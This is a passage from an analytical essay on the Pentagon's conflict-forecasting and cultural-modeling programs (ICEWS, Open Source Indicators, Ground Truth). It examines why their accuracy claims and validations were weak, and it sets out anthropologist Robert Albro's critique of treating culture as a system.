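DARPA tested the teams' models on data that had not been used to build them, and measured accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that were right, including forecasts of no crisis. Precision is the share of predicted crises that happened, and recall is the share of actual crises that the model predicted. Schrodt lists the benchmarks as 80 percent accuracy, 75 percent precision and 80 percent recall.

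Schrodt names only Lockheed's team as having passed. According to a DARPA chart he reproduces, the team met the standard for rebellion, insurgency, ethnic or religious violence, and an overall index of intensity. The chart does not list domestic or international crises among the passes.

The Duke team published different measures for its own models, including the area under the curve. This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen crisis month a higher probability than a randomly chosen quiet month. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Duke's models scored from 0.92 for ethnic violence to 0.98 for international crises on data held back for testing.

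Schrodt also tried to forecast the ICEWS crises six months ahead with GDELT, a larger collection of event data, and reported precision and recall for each type:

| Forecast | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS benchmark (2005–2006) | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Ethnic or religious violence (2007–2008) | 84% | 75% | 98% |
| Rebellion (2005–2006) | 67% | 87% | 91% |
| Conflict between states (2005–2006) | 66% | 65% | 92% |
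| Conflict between states (2007–2008) | 64% | 92% | 95% |

The comparison is rough because the benchmark applied to quarterly forecasts and these were monthly. All four forecasts easily beat the benchmark for accuracy, but only the one for ethnic or religious violence reached the benchmark for recall. The rebellion model was right 91 percent of the time but missed a third of the months with a rebellion.

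Boiney and Foster, writing for the HSCB program's systems engineer, later reported that ICEWS had more than 80 percent accuracy and recall. The program had taken over support for ICEWS by then, so they were not outside evaluators. The figure may well be correct, but a forecaster with no ability to predict events could match it.

### The rule "same as last month"

One year in the 29 countries gives 348 country-months. Suppose three of the countries have insurgencies all year and a fourth has one from July through December. Then 42 country-months have an insurgency and 306 do not.

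A lazy analyst forecasts that each country will be the same next month as it was last month. The analyst is wrong only once, about the fourth country in July, and right the other 347 times. Other rules that take no thought also do well:

| Rule | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | New insurgencies foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is never an insurgency | 87.9% | – | 0% | 0 of 1 |
| Same as last month | 99.7% | 100% | 97.6% | 0 of 1 |
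| Same as six months ago | 98.3% | 100% | 85.7% | 0 of 1 |

The first rule passes DARPA's benchmark for accuracy, and the other two pass all three benchmarks. The last rule passes even though it misses the new insurgency all year. A forecaster who always predicts peace fails the benchmarks for precision and recall, but one who simply expects existing wars to continue can pass them.

Commanders already know about existing wars, so they need warning of onsets, the starts of new crises. Onsets are so rare that a system's success or failure in predicting them barely affects its overall score. Tikuisis and colleagues quote a critic who wrote that early warning models had "minimal value beyond confirming what is commonly known."

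Duke's most demanding test of its insurgency model was a set of forecasts for January to March 2011, made with data that had not existed when the researchers built the model. They had adjusted their models to do well on the data held back for testing, and recognized that even those scores might be too high. The Philippines ranked first, with a probability of 0.996, and India second, with 0.487. Both countries had insurgencies, but Maoist guerrillas had been fighting there for years. Bangladesh and Laos were almost level with India, at 0.481 and 0.473, but had only scattered incidents. The ranking was sensible, but it included no new insurgency for the model to predict.

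### New crises

In 2010, Sean O'Brien, the project's director at DARPA, reported how well ICEWS had predicted the onset of crises. According to a summary by Tikuisis and colleagues, its overall accuracy was above 90 percent, but it correctly predicted fewer than 56 percent of the beginnings and endings of crises within the year they occurred. It did poorly on domestic political crises, which might have given early notice of rebellions and ethnic violence.

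Tikuisis and colleagues had the same trouble with their model. For one group of nine unstable countries, they divided the record into 697 half-month periods, 45 of which contained a crisis. The model predicted two of the 45. Its accuracy was 93.5 percent, the same as it would have been if the model had never predicted a crisis. For Yemen, the model predicted seven crises in the test year, and none matched the one that occurred. They concluded that their forecasts were not good enough for practical use.

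In 2011, WIRED criticized ICEWS for missing the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010. Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation*, a 2013 post from the Duke team, replies that ICEWS covered only Asia at the time. That is a fair answer, because a system cannot forecast a revolt in Egypt without data on Egypt.

The team later built a model for the whole world, however, and tested it on the same year. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, report 94 percent accuracy, 86 percent precision and 70 percent recall. The model gave a probability above one half to 199 of the 286 country-months with armed conflict, and raised 33 false alarms in the other 1,781. Four of the conflicts were new. These are the probabilities it gave them for the month in which each one began:

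- Senegal, December 2011: 26 percent
- Nigeria, March 2011: 11 percent
- Libya, March 2011: 0.044 percent, or about 1 in 2,300
- Syria, October 2011: 0.037 percent, or about 1 in 2,700

The probabilities had barely changed from the month before. An analyst who treated any probability above 5 percent as a warning would have correctly flagged Senegal and Nigeria, but would also have raised 163 false alarms and still missed Libya and Syria. Better coverage alone would not have enabled this model to predict the wars of the Arab Spring.

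The model's design may explain the misses. Like the earlier insurgency model, it gave each country its own starting level, which would tend to be low for a country with little recent fighting. It also treated very autocratic countries as safer than those between autocracy and democracy, and Libya and Syria were both dictatorships.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge these failures and argue that one benefit of forecasting is learning what a model got wrong. But they chose not to compare the model with a simple rule based on past conflict, because they said such a rule could not explain why rare events begin. That is a good reason not to use the rule as a theory of war, but an officer deciding whether to rely on the model would still want to know whether it forecast better than the rule.

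Their evidence of progress has a similar weakness. They used the well-known 2003 civil war model by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin to predict conflicts from 2000 to 2009. With a warning threshold of 10 percent, it predicted 15 of 40 new conflicts and raised 245 false alarms. The Duke model's results look far better, but most of its correct predictions were for further months of wars already under way, while Fearon and Laitin's model was scored only on new ones.

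Two other results are less encouraging than they first look. *Predicting Intra-State Conflict Onset* (D'Orazio, Yonamine and Schrodt, 2011) searched the ICEWS data for telltale sequences of events and forecast conflict one and two months ahead with more than 75 percent accuracy. But the test used all the sequences that came before conflict and only a sample of those that came before peace, so peace was far less common in the test than in real life. In the imaginary year above, a method that was right 75 percent of the time would have a three-in-four chance of catching the one new insurgency and would raise more than 75 false alarms. Schrodt wrote in 2015 that searches for such trigger sequences had generally failed, and that he leaned toward thinking people see them only in hindsight.

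The other result is a single successful forecast. In June 2012 Paraguay's parliament removed the president after a hasty impeachment. AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest* reports that analysts using ICEWS had forecast a possible domestic political crisis there three months earlier. The crisis did occur, and few people had been watching Paraguay. But the example comes from a Lockheed manager, and its value depends on how many other countries received similar warnings that spring and stayed calm.

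Supporters of such models can reply that human experts are no better. Ward and colleagues cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected more than 28,000 predictions from over 250 experts and found them only slightly more accurate than coin flips. A model also covers every country every month, and anyone can check its past forecasts against events. These are good reasons to use models to rank risks across many countries, but most systems still cannot predict when a particular war will start. The European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2024) says that data can help assess levels of risk, but that precise warnings of an imminent outbreak are rarely possible.

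### Open Source Indicators

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the Open Source Indicators program from April 2012 to April 2015 to get earlier signals from a wider range of data. According to IARPA, teams trained software on social media, web searches, Wikipedia edits, satellite images, online reservations and financial markets to find patterns that came before civil unrest, election results and outbreaks of disease. One of the systems was EMBERS, which Brookings' *Uncomfortable Ground Truths* (2020) lists among American efforts to forecast the onset of civil unrest.

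The program's forecasts were easier to test than those of ICEWS. IARPA scored them against thousands of real events in Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, while the worldwide Duke model had four new conflicts to predict. A large number of events makes a score more reliable, but it can also make forecasting easier. In a city with protests every week, a forecast of another protest next week will usually be right. As with ICEWS, a fair test would compare the software's forecasts with a simple forecast that the usual pattern would continue.

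The two programs also had similar kinds of input. A rise in searches for bus routes to the capital might reveal that people plan to march, but software can use that rise without any account of what the marchers value. Schrodt wrote in the month the program ended that it was still unclear whether such methods could forecast politics without a theory to guide what researchers looked for.

### What happened to the data

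After DARPA's phase of ICEWS, the Office of Naval Research paid to extend it to the rest of the world. The project's most widely available product was its event data. After a long delay, Harvard University's online archive released the records for 1996 to 2014 in March 2015, with a promise of monthly updates that would run a year behind.

A newer coding program produced these records from about 200 news sources and put about 80 percent of events in the right category. The list of actors had grown to more than 100,000 entries. Duplicate stories remained a problem, and the number of events per day varied by at least a factor of two over the years, almost certainly because the mix of news sources had changed. A researcher could easily mistake an increase in the count for a rise in unrest.

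Schrodt checked the data against a set drawn only from the BBC's summaries of world broadcasts. He compared the two sets' weekly counts of events between pairs of countries and found typical correlations of about 0.45, where 1 would mean the counts rose and fell together perfectly. He considered this surprisingly high for such different collections. Agreement was lowest for physical conflict, the category that matters most in a crisis warning.

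He also urged researchers to replace CAMEO, the coding scheme he had helped design for studying mediation in violent conflicts. It had no good categories for routine democratic politics such as elections and parliamentary debates. The ICEWS data series ended in 2023, and its successor, POLECAT, uses a new coding scheme, PLOVER.

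## Why could most cultural models not be validated?

Few cultural models produced anything as easy to check as an ICEWS forecast. Checking the Army's simulation of Amarah, for example, would have required polling the real city during a war, at both the start and end of the simulated year.

In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed military models of individuals, organizations and societies (IOS). Its chapter on validation, *Common Challenges in IOS Modeling*, notes that most of the Pentagon's validation work had dealt with vehicles, aircraft and other equipment. Models of equipment are easier to validate because people agree on the theory and can test it. For a moving vehicle, distance equals speed multiplied by time, and an engineer can drive the vehicle across a test range, time it and compare the result with the model. For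 models of human behavior, the committee found neither generally accepted theories nor clean experiments. It quoted two researchers who wrote in 2005 that validation of such models was "rarely, if ever done."

### What stood in the way

A validation test needs data that the developers have not already used. If they adjust a model until it reproduces five years of violence in Baghdad, its match with those years is no evidence that it is right. *Why Models Don't Forecast*, a draft from about 2010 by McNamara, an anthropologist at Sandia National Laboratories, explains why a second set of data is hard to get. A study of how an idea spreads, or of what causes violence between groups, could span many countries and several decades.

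Often there was hardly enough data for the first set. The committee compared an officer about to enter a village with a farmer deciding how to grow corn. The farmer can average many years of rainfall and harvests, but the officer has no such record, because nobody has entered that village a hundred times under similar conditions. Agent-based models, even with only a few variables, could also produce so much simulated data that most of it had no real data to be compared with, so researchers usually checked only a small part of the output.

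Data on culture also depended heavily on who collected it, since a catalog of customs reflects the observer's judgment. Using several independent observers would make the catalog less subjective but cost more. Other models scored whole cultures on a few general scales, such as those the psychologist Geert Hofstede devised. To produce these scores, researchers needed answers from willing members of each culture, and they had to collect them again as the culture changed.

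Developers also lacked an agreed theory to test. Silverman's team had said this about its simulated villages, and McNamara points out that scholars from different disciplines can give competing but equally credible explanations of the same event. Many of their theories are too vague to be proved wrong. If a theory holds that people resist outsiders who threaten their honor, a riot after a raid would fit it, but if the villagers stayed quiet, its supporters could say that they had not felt dishonored. A programmer has to replace such terms with numbers of his or her own choosing. If the model then fails, the fault could lie in the theory, the numbers, the data or all three.

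Forecasts of human behavior are also hard to check because people, unlike the weather, can react to them. Suppose a model indicates that insurgents will attack a market on Friday, so the police send extra officers, and nothing happens. Either the forecast was wrong or the police deterred the attack, and the record for Friday would be the same. To tell which, an analyst would need to know what would have happened without the extra officers. Bharathy and Silverman (2012), in *Holistically Evaluating Agent Based Social System Models*, include such counterfactuals among the main difficulties they faced in evaluating their models of whole countries. Insurgents also learn, so if the police keep sending extra officers on Fridays, they might attack on another day.

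Even a relationship that a model captures correctly may later change. The Noorzai clan in Silverman's Afghan village first fought the Taliban and later rejoined them, so a model based on either period would be wrong about the clan's loyalty in the other. The National Academies chapter *Recommendations for Military-Sponsored Modeling Research* criticizes models that give each cultural group a single, fixed identity. A person's most important loyalty can change with the situation. For example, a man might side with his tribe in a quarrel over land and with his party in an election.

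### Two models of a quieter town

Even a model that matches every known fact may be wrong, because a rival model may match them just as well. The committee called this observational equivalence. An invented example shows how much trouble it can cause. Over five months, the Army steps up its patrols in a town while an aid agency hires more and more laborers, and attacks fall:

| Month | Jobs | Daily patrols | Attacks |
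|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| 3 | 200 | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 300 | 15 | 30 |
| 5 | 400 | 20 | 20 |

One team believes that young men with wages stop planting bombs. Its model is

attacks = 60 − (0.1 × jobs).

Another team believes that patrols keep the bombers away. Its model is

attacks = 60 − (2 × patrols).

Both models match all five months exactly. If the patrols leave in the sixth month and the 400 jobs remain, the first model forecasts 20 attacks and the second forecasts 60. The commander deciding whether to withdraw the patrols needs to know which model is right, but cannot tell from the record.

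Compromises between the two fit just as well. Let w be the share of the improvement that is due to jobs. The formula

attacks = 60 − (0.1 × w × jobs) − (2 × (1 − w) × patrols)

matches the whole table for any w from 0 to 1. Once the patrols have gone, it gives 60 − 40w attacks, which could be any number from 20 to 60.

More months like these would not help, because jobs and patrols would still rise together. Someone would have to change one without the other, for instance by withdrawing patrols from a random half of a group of similar towns. Few commanders would agree to that in a war. Comparing towns without such an experiment could mislead, because the Army probably sends the most patrols to the most violent places, which would make patrols appear to cause attacks. This example has only one unknown number and a perfectly tidy record, whereas a simulated village could have hundreds of uncertain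 weights, and its developers had to compare it with patchy reports.

### Asking experts

Since decisive tests were so rare, many developers relied on face validation, in which experts say whether a model and its output look plausible. These checks could be very informal. The US Joint Forces Command used a huge simulation of Jakarta to study fighting in cities, and the committee could not tell whether anyone had checked it beyond the "looks okay" test. The committee added that this was not unusual for large simulations. Similarly, Bharathy and Silverman write that builders of simple agent-based models often look for patterns in the output, tell a story about them and treat the model as valid if the story resembles real events.

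Experts can catch obvious errors, such as simulated shopkeepers in a devout Iraqi town all opening during Friday prayers, but they judge a model against their own picture of the society, which may be wrong. The two experts in the raid example got opposite advice, and each would presumably have found their own version plausible. The risk is greater when reviewers have the same background as the people who supplied the model's content. American officers who had served around Amarah might well have approved the beliefs in that model, including the mistaken ones.

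The HSCB program's own reviews were a more thorough form of face validation. According to Boiney and Foster, the program put its more mature projects through an evaluation in three stages:

1. The project team addressed ten standard criteria. For one of them, it had to demonstrate how its system could work with other systems.
2. The team spent a day demonstrating its work to a panel and answering questions about the technology and the theory behind it. The panel included social scientists, computer scientists, modeling specialists and military operations analysts.
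3. The panel's assessments went into a report for the program's leaders, with recommendations for further research, development and transition.

The experts were to judge a model's main factors, the relationships among them and the causal reasoning. A separate assessment looked for gaps and technical risks across the whole program.

The program believed that models of societies contain deep uncertainty, which verification and validation cannot remove, so it did not expect these reviews to show that a model's forecasts were right. In its view, a model should help officers imagine a wider range of futures and choose a plan that would work in as many of them as possible. This is sensible advice for the commander of the quieter town, who could keep both models, withdraw the patrols a few at a time and watch the number of attacks.

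A model can only widen an officer's view if the futures it shows are realistic, so it still needs to be validated. If both teams have overlooked a truce between two local militias, the commander will prepare for the two futures they predicted and may face a different one. Boiney and Foster write that experts also checked whether the models conveyed awareness of a situation and its options in a way users found acceptable. That check is useful, but it doesn't show that a model is accurate, because users can accept a false picture.

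### Validation for action

The Research Council's committee thought the Pentagon's rules for validation, which came from the physical sciences, did not suit models of people. It proposed "validation for action," which starts with what the user wants to do. A model should be realistic enough to support that action. More realism can do harm, because if developers keep adding detail, the model eventually becomes as hard to interpret as the real world.

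The committee returned to its example of the corn farmer, this time deciding whether to buy fertilizer. Normally the farmer would want to know the chance of rain and how well fertilizer works in wet and dry years. But suppose a government program pays for all the fertilizer, and the fertilizer raises the yield whether or not it rains. The farmer should then use it, so a model that forecasts rain badly is still good enough for this decision.

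The committee then turned to soldiers who want to occupy a village with as few casualties as possible on either side. Its table gave the expected result of each way of entering under different conditions. Part of it, in paraphrase, was:

| How the soldiers enter | Hostile mayor, armed resistance | Hostile mayor, no resistance | Mayor not hostile, no resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With weapons on show | Both sides fire; a few villagers probably die | Villagers demonstrate; a few get roughed up | The mayor tries to negotiate; villagers resist passively |
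| As a small group, to negotiate | The resistance probably takes the group captive | The mayor negotiates and lets the group go | The mayor negotiates for food and medicine |
| With food and medicine | The mayor forbids handing them out; both sides fire, with no casualties | The mayor forbids handing them out and tells the soldiers to leave | The mayor welcomes the soldiers and asks for more |

To validate this model, a reviewer would check that the list of actions is complete, that the conditions cover what the soldiers might meet, and that each result is believable. The committee found faults of all three kinds in its own table. The table omits some of the soldiers' options, such as choosing between dawn and night or dropping leaflets first. It also leaves out the case of a friendly mayor in a village with an armed resistance, and it ignores the villagers' religion, which might matter more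 than the mayor. Most results are given as if they were certain.

Such a review can greatly improve a plan, and it requires no theory of society. It is weakest at checking the predicted results. Arriving with food and medicine looks attractive because the table shows no deaths in any column, even when the two sides exchange fire. That prediction is a guess, and if the gun battle would in fact kill several villagers, the best choice might change. The committee accepted that such entries would have to be subjective judgments, expressed as probabilities. The fertilizer example works without an accurate forecast because the farmer's best choice is the same in every case. The officer's best choice depends on the forecast, so the earlier obstacles to validation still apply.

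The standard itself is also open to objection. The committee wrote that usefulness was "the ultimate criterion for validation" and that military users would be its ultimate judges. But an officer can find a model useful because it is quick, looks impressive or supports a plan the officer already prefers. McNamara warns that people give more weight to evidence that agrees with them, and that a simulation can make their existing ideas look more credible than they are. The commander of the quieter town, for example, might find the jobs model useful for justifying a withdrawal until the attacks resumed.

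Beyond user satisfaction, the committee wanted users and developers to agree on a model's purpose and criteria for success before they began, and it wanted different teams to work on the same problem with the same data. Such a test could be rigorous. For example, half of a group of planning staffs could use the model while the other half worked without it, and independent judges could compare their decisions with what later happened. The judges would still need a reliable record of events, and the planners would need to make enough similar decisions for the comparison to be meaningful.

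### What the Sandia researchers found

Researchers at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, were among those who examined these models most closely. Sandia had formal procedures for checking the simulations it used to assess the nuclear stockpile, and the researchers asked whether the same approach could work for models of thought and society. They concluded that in both cases, decision-makers should demand more evidence for a model when the decision is more serious.

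In *R&D for Computational Cognitive and Social Models*, McNamara, Trucano and colleagues (2008) wrote that the field did not routinely evaluate its models in a rigorous or systematic way. Federal agencies had invested in models for analysts and decision-makers but had been less consistent in checking whether those models were accurate or relevant. Researchers tended to build each model from scratch, which made it hard to compare models or build on earlier work. They cite an earlier paper that attributes this partly to the appeal of creating miniature worlds.

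The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, then paid for a broader study. McNamara and Trucano gathered more than 900 books and articles, and in October 2010 they discussed their conclusions with other specialists at a workshop in Santa Fe. Most of the sixteen participants had helped to build models for decision-makers. McNamara, Trucano and Gieseler reported on the workshop in *Challenges in Computational Social Modeling and Simulation for National Security Decision-Making* (2011).

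One of its main complaints was that modelers rarely specified their predictions. They did not agree on what "prediction" meant, although many wanted to claim that their models could predict. A customer cannot hold modelers to account without a clear prediction. For example, nobody can refute the claim that a province is becoming unstable unless the modeler defines instability and gives a date by which it will occur. The ICEWS forecasts met this standard, whatever their other weaknesses.

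The report also found that social scientists had too little input. Government agencies often gave modeling priority over social science in these projects, so a programmer might borrow a theory or dataset without knowing how uncertain it was. The shortage of anthropologists on the HSCB teams gives this some support. The workshop was a discussion among invited specialists rather than a survey of projects, so it cannot show how common each fault was, though many of the participants were describing their own field.

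McNamara goes further in *Why Models Don't Forecast*. "Models don't forecast because people forecast," she writes. Software produces information, and a person decides whether it has any bearing on the future. She mainly compares this work with weather forecasting, where meteorologists combine model output with other information and their own judgment. They record precise forecasts, soon learn whether they were right, and study how the public understands them. People in different cities, for example, understood "a 30 percent chance of rain" differently. The US National Weather Service issues tens of millions of forecasts a year, so its staff get constant practice, while someone modeling a tribal revolt might wait years to check one forecast.

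The slogan is too strong if taken literally, because researchers could score the ICEWS probabilities without considering how analysts interpreted them. But someone still had to decide whether a probability of 11 percent justified a warning, explain it to a commander and find out afterward whether the warning had helped. McNamara's practical point is that the Pentagon should have tested this whole process, not only the software.

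### The value of building a model

Modelers had a good answer to much of this criticism. They said people learn from building a model even when it cannot predict anything. Bharathy and Silverman accept that no model can represent reality faithfully, and that chance and the influence of earlier events rule out precise forecasts. In their view, understanding usually comes from taking part in the modeling rather than from its results. Modeling makes people's reasoning visible and gives them something specific to discuss.

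McNamara and colleagues agreed in their workshop report that building a model might be worth more than the finished model. The work forces people to state their assumptions, make unspoken knowledge explicit, and notice where they disagree or lack data. For example, the two teams that modeled the quieter town might have argued for months about the causes of violence before writing down their models. Afterward, they would know exactly what they disagreed about and which observation could settle it.

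This is a strong argument for having officers and regional specialists build models together, but a much weaker one for giving officers finished software, because most of the learning happens before the software reaches them. McNamara says that national security projects commonly threw their products "over the fence" to users who had played no part in the design. An officer who received a model that way got its numbers without the arguments behind them.

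The National Academies describe one way to avoid this. Researchers and the people who face a problem repeatedly go through fieldwork, role-playing games, model building and computer experiments together. The aim is to help the participants manage the problem over time, not to give a final answer. This would be hard to do with Afghan villagers in the middle of a war, and Pentagon officers changed posts often enough that many would have left before the second round.

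Bharathy and Silverman wrote that detailed models were useful "provided they are properly validated," and did not offer learning as a substitute for validation. They recommended combining several imperfect checks, such as asking experts about the model, comparing its account of cause and effect with real events, and testing its output against records of both individual choices and the state of the country. A model that passes several independent checks deserves more trust than one that passes a single check. But several checks cost more than one, and Bharathy and Silverman also reported that money for validation was limited.

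### Ground Truth: societies with known rules

Four years after the HSCB program ended, DARPA (2017) announced a program called Ground Truth to test social scientists' methods on simulated societies whose causes and effects were fully known. The societies were simulated because nobody knows the true rules of a real one. The program's manager, Adam Russell, said that the real world operates by changing rules "that we don't understand very well." According to DARPA's program page, *Ground Truth*, little was known about how accurate social science models were.

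Four teams each built a simulated world: one of city life, one of financial governance, one of a population facing hurricanes and one of geopolitical conflict. Two research teams, led by the University of Chicago and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, studied all four worlds without seeing the code. They could request data much as they would in a real country, through methods from interviews with simulated people to statistical analysis, and they could run experiments. A separate group passed on every request and answer so that nobody could leak the worlds' rules.

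The researchers took three kinds of test in each world, and repeated them over three rounds as the worlds changed:

- To *explain* a world, they drew a diagram of its variables, with arrows from causes to effects. The evaluators compared it with a diagram of the real code.
- To *predict*, they answered questions about the world's future, including what would happen if conditions changed.
- To *prescribe*, they recommended actions to reach a given goal, and the builders could try the actions out.

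These were the lowest and highest scores of the two teams, with precision and recall now applied to variables and causal links instead of crises:

| Test | Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain: variables | Precision | 50% | 100% |
| Explain: variables | Recall | 6% | 62% |
| Explain: causal links | Precision | 0% | 43% |
| Explain: causal links | Recall | 0% | 27% |
| Predict | Answers within the acceptable range | 4% | 75% |
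| Prescribe | Answers within the acceptable range | 25% | 100% |

The teams missed many real variables, though they seldom invented any. They did much worse at identifying causal links. No team found more than 27 percent of the links in any world, and more than half of the links in every diagram were wrong. This was partly because the teams could not link variables they had missed. The scores for prediction and prescription leave out the geopolitical conflict world, where a fault in the simulation's results made evaluation impossible.

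Some teams therefore predicted fairly well in worlds they did not understand. The researchers said their prediction methods had largely ignored their own causal diagrams and worked directly from the data. In the quieter town, both models would also have predicted well until the patrols left.

In the program, more data did not reliably improve results, despite the common hope that it would solve the problem. The evaluators found no significant link between the amount of data a team collected and its score on any test, although data did help explain some of the results when considered with other factors. A third team, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, analyzed the data the other two had collected and then everything the simulations had produced. With the full data, its results were equal or better in the worlds of hurricanes and geopolitical conflict, but worse in the world of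 financial governance.

These comparisons are weak, because there were only a few teams and worlds, and the worlds grew more complex as the researchers gained data and experience. The low scores for causal links are stronger evidence, because the simulated worlds were far simpler than any real society and the researchers could run experiments that would be impossible or unethical with real people. The developers of the Amarah model had neither advantage, so they are unlikely to have found most of the causes of opinion in a city at war.

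The test may have been harder than real life in one respect, though. Someone who studies Iraq can draw on history, language and a lifetime of dealing with other people, but none of these reveals the rules a programmer has made up for a simulated world. The Chicago team (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues) argues in *Does big data serve policy?* (2022) that large amounts of data are of little use to policy without context. The team found that combining methods could reveal structure in the simulated worlds that single methods missed. It concluded that a social science fit to guide policy would have to "endure more failure" and "maintain more uncertainty" than its institutions now support.

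## Can culture be treated as a system of values and rules?

The simulated societies in DARPA's Ground Truth program followed rules that programmers had written. Modelers and anthropologists disagreed about whether real societies have rules of that kind, and more data would not have settled this. If a village's culture is not a set of shared values and rules, the numbers a programmer needs do not exist, and even a perfect survey could not supply them.

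Robert Albro, an anthropologist at American University, argued against treating culture as a system. His essay, *Mining Sentiments*, appeared in the 2011 workshop report by McNamara and colleagues. Many anthropologists had ethical reasons for refusing military work, but Albro's argument does not depend on those reasons. The modelers also had serious arguments, some of them from anthropology.

### Culture as a kind of grammar

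Kathleen Carley, a leading modeler at Carnegie Mellon University, thought of culture as something like a grammar. Few English speakers could state the rule that puts "big" before "red" in "a big red house," but nearly all of them follow it, and such rules let them produce sentences that nobody has said before. In a 2005 paper that Albro quotes, Carley and Pietro Panzarasa described culture as a "collective cognitive system," in which many minds interact according to an underlying grammar. The whole can have properties that no single member has. Carley also thought culture could change, and wrote in 2009 that people, groups, beliefs and activities change together.

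Cognitive anthropologists had worked this way for decades. They collected the words a people used for some part of life and looked for the distinctions behind them. English, for example, uses "uncle" for both a father's brother and a mother's brother, while Arabic has a separate word for each. An outsider can learn that distinction and encode it in a program.

The grammar view does not require everyone to agree. In what Sieck, Rasmussen and Smart call Cultural Network Analysis, a culture is a network of ideas, including concepts, values and causal beliefs, spread among the members of a population. Some villagers might connect foreign soldiers with bombs while others connect them with wages, and the model could include both links.

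In *Challenges for Human, Social, Cultural, and Behavioral Modeling*, Numrich and Tolk (2010) argue on more practical grounds that nobody could safely combine data from physical scientists, social scientists and military users, because these groups lacked a common vocabulary and the social sciences had no agreed categories. For example, one team might count everyone born into a tribe and find 4,000 members. A year later, another team might count only those who would answer the sheikh's call and find 900. A planner who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that the tribe had collapsed. Researchers who compile records of terrorist attacks avoid such mistakes with a code book, which lists every variable and explains how to interpret it.

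Numrich and Tolk wanted to model only the parts of a culture that a military user needed, so they thought the user should first say what the model was for. They argued that a commander who needs to know which fragile state may turn violent can probably do without details of tribal customs, while one fighting in the Afghan province of Helmand needs much finer knowledge of the people there.

They also knew that facts alone do not explain how people react. Four hours of reliable electricity a day would please many people in West Africa, but might start a riot in Atlantic City. A modeler could represent this with a simple formula:

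discontent = hours expected − hours supplied.

If people expect 2 hours in one place and 24 in the other, the same supply gives −2 and 20. The difference comes entirely from what people think they are entitled to, which pollsters can ask about. This is probably the best answer to the claim that numbers cannot represent what an event means to people.

### Albro's argument

Albro's case against the modelers has four steps:

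1. Culture is something people do in public. They disagree about what it means, they share it unevenly, and it changes with their history.
2. A computer needs variables, so modelers reduce culture to core values or opinions.
3. The modelers choose variables that fit the categories their military customers already use.
4. The model's output therefore tells the customers largely what they believed before.

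Early anthropologists also described a culture as a single whole, the "total way of life" of a people, but Albro writes that most of their successors have given this up. Two brothers in a village might disagree about whether a job with the police would shame the family, with both appealing to honor and citing their grandfather. A modeler could truthfully record that both value honor highly, but couldn't tell from this which of them will take the job. That depends on what honor comes to mean in their quarrel and on who persuades whom.

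The second step is to put the anthropologist's notes into a standard format. Anthropologists usually write up long fieldwork as a narrative, called an ethnography, but developers told Albro that "unstructured" narratives were usually of no use to them. Soldiers and field researchers instead sorted what they learned under standard headings, such as the military's list of areas, structures, capabilities, organizations, people and events. Some Human Terrain teams replaced open-ended reports with rigid questionnaires that they could load into a database. Major General Michael Flynn, the senior military intelligence officer in Afghanistan, wanted more narrative reports on Afghan districts. At a 2010 workshop described in the National Research Council's *Modeling Sociocultural Behavior* (2011), Albro pointed out that these reports could be standardized too. To be useful to modelers, they would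 have to follow a set format, and anything unexpected would probably not fit.

Many developers preferred to collect text from websites and use software to sort it into positive and negative opinions, a technique from market research. Albro objects that a religious belief is a claim about the universe, not a product review. "God is greatest" can be a prayer, a cheer or a battle cry, and a program that counts favorable words would give all three the same score.

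For the third step, Albro relies on military documents and conversations with developers. A Marine Corps working group said in 2004 that "culture is simply another element of terrain." It chose the word because every marine already knew what terrain was. Users then wanted to see culture on a map, so the software had to include geographic data, one developer told Albro. Another developer, who had built a tool for winning tribal support, said that the tool's cultural knowledge and the ways of collecting and displaying it had to match military doctrine on psychological operations and intelligence, because otherwise "it won't get used."

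Jessica Glicken Turnley, a consultant who had worked on such models, explained at the National Research Council workshop that the word "terrain" misleads because people, unlike a hill, respond to a soldier who walks among them. The soldier responds to them in turn, and what Turnley called culture exists in that exchange.

### The hermeneutic circle

A reader understands each sentence of a book partly through an idea of what the whole book is about, but gets that idea from the sentences, so no reader can start without assumptions. Philosophers call this circular dependence the hermeneutic circle, after hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. Albro uses the term for an interpreter who never gets beyond their existing beliefs.

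A hypothetical case shows how a model could trap its users in this way. A questionnaire has a box for the name of the village's tribal leader, and soldiers fill it in nearly everywhere because a polite villager will name somebody. In several villages, people take their disputes to a schoolteacher, but the form has no place to record this. The software maps the named leaders and recommends winning them over. The staff now believe that tribal leaders run the district, which they had already assumed when they made the form.

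Borrowing a phrase from the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, Albro describes the Pentagon as looking for "algorithmic solutions to hermeneutic problems." An algorithm is a fixed procedure for getting from an input to an answer, so its users cannot learn from it that they have asked the wrong question.

Albro's evidence clearly shows that developers had a strong incentive to repeat their customers' categories. The evidence for how often this made a model wrong is weaker, because the essay offers remarks from several unnamed developers and does not compare any model with the society it represented. The process is also less circular than Albro suggests, since even a form with a bad question can produce a surprising answer, such as a name that no American officer has heard.

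Philosophers such as Hans-Georg Gadamer thought that readers could correct their assumptions as they moved around the hermeneutic circle. A reader who expects a comedy, for example, will revise that expectation if the story turns out to be tragic. An ethnographer also starts with assumptions, but spends months among people who can point out a foolish question and explain what to ask instead. The developers of the Amarah model took its beliefs from American reports and experience, and gave the people of Amarah no chance to correct them. A model is most open to Albro's charge when nobody from the society it describes can correct its categories, which is a problem developers can do something about.

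According to McNamara and colleagues, several participants in the Santa Fe workshop disputed Albro's account of anthropology. They pointed out that the discipline has a quantitative tradition, and that some anthropologists and sociologists regard culture as a consensus shared by most members of a group. The participants did not agree on whether a computer could represent culture in either sense. Another participant defended the word "system" because the Pentagon openly wanted to influence behavior, and a system is something one can intervene in. The Pentagon's aim explains why it liked the word, but is not evidence that culture is a system in which it could intervene.

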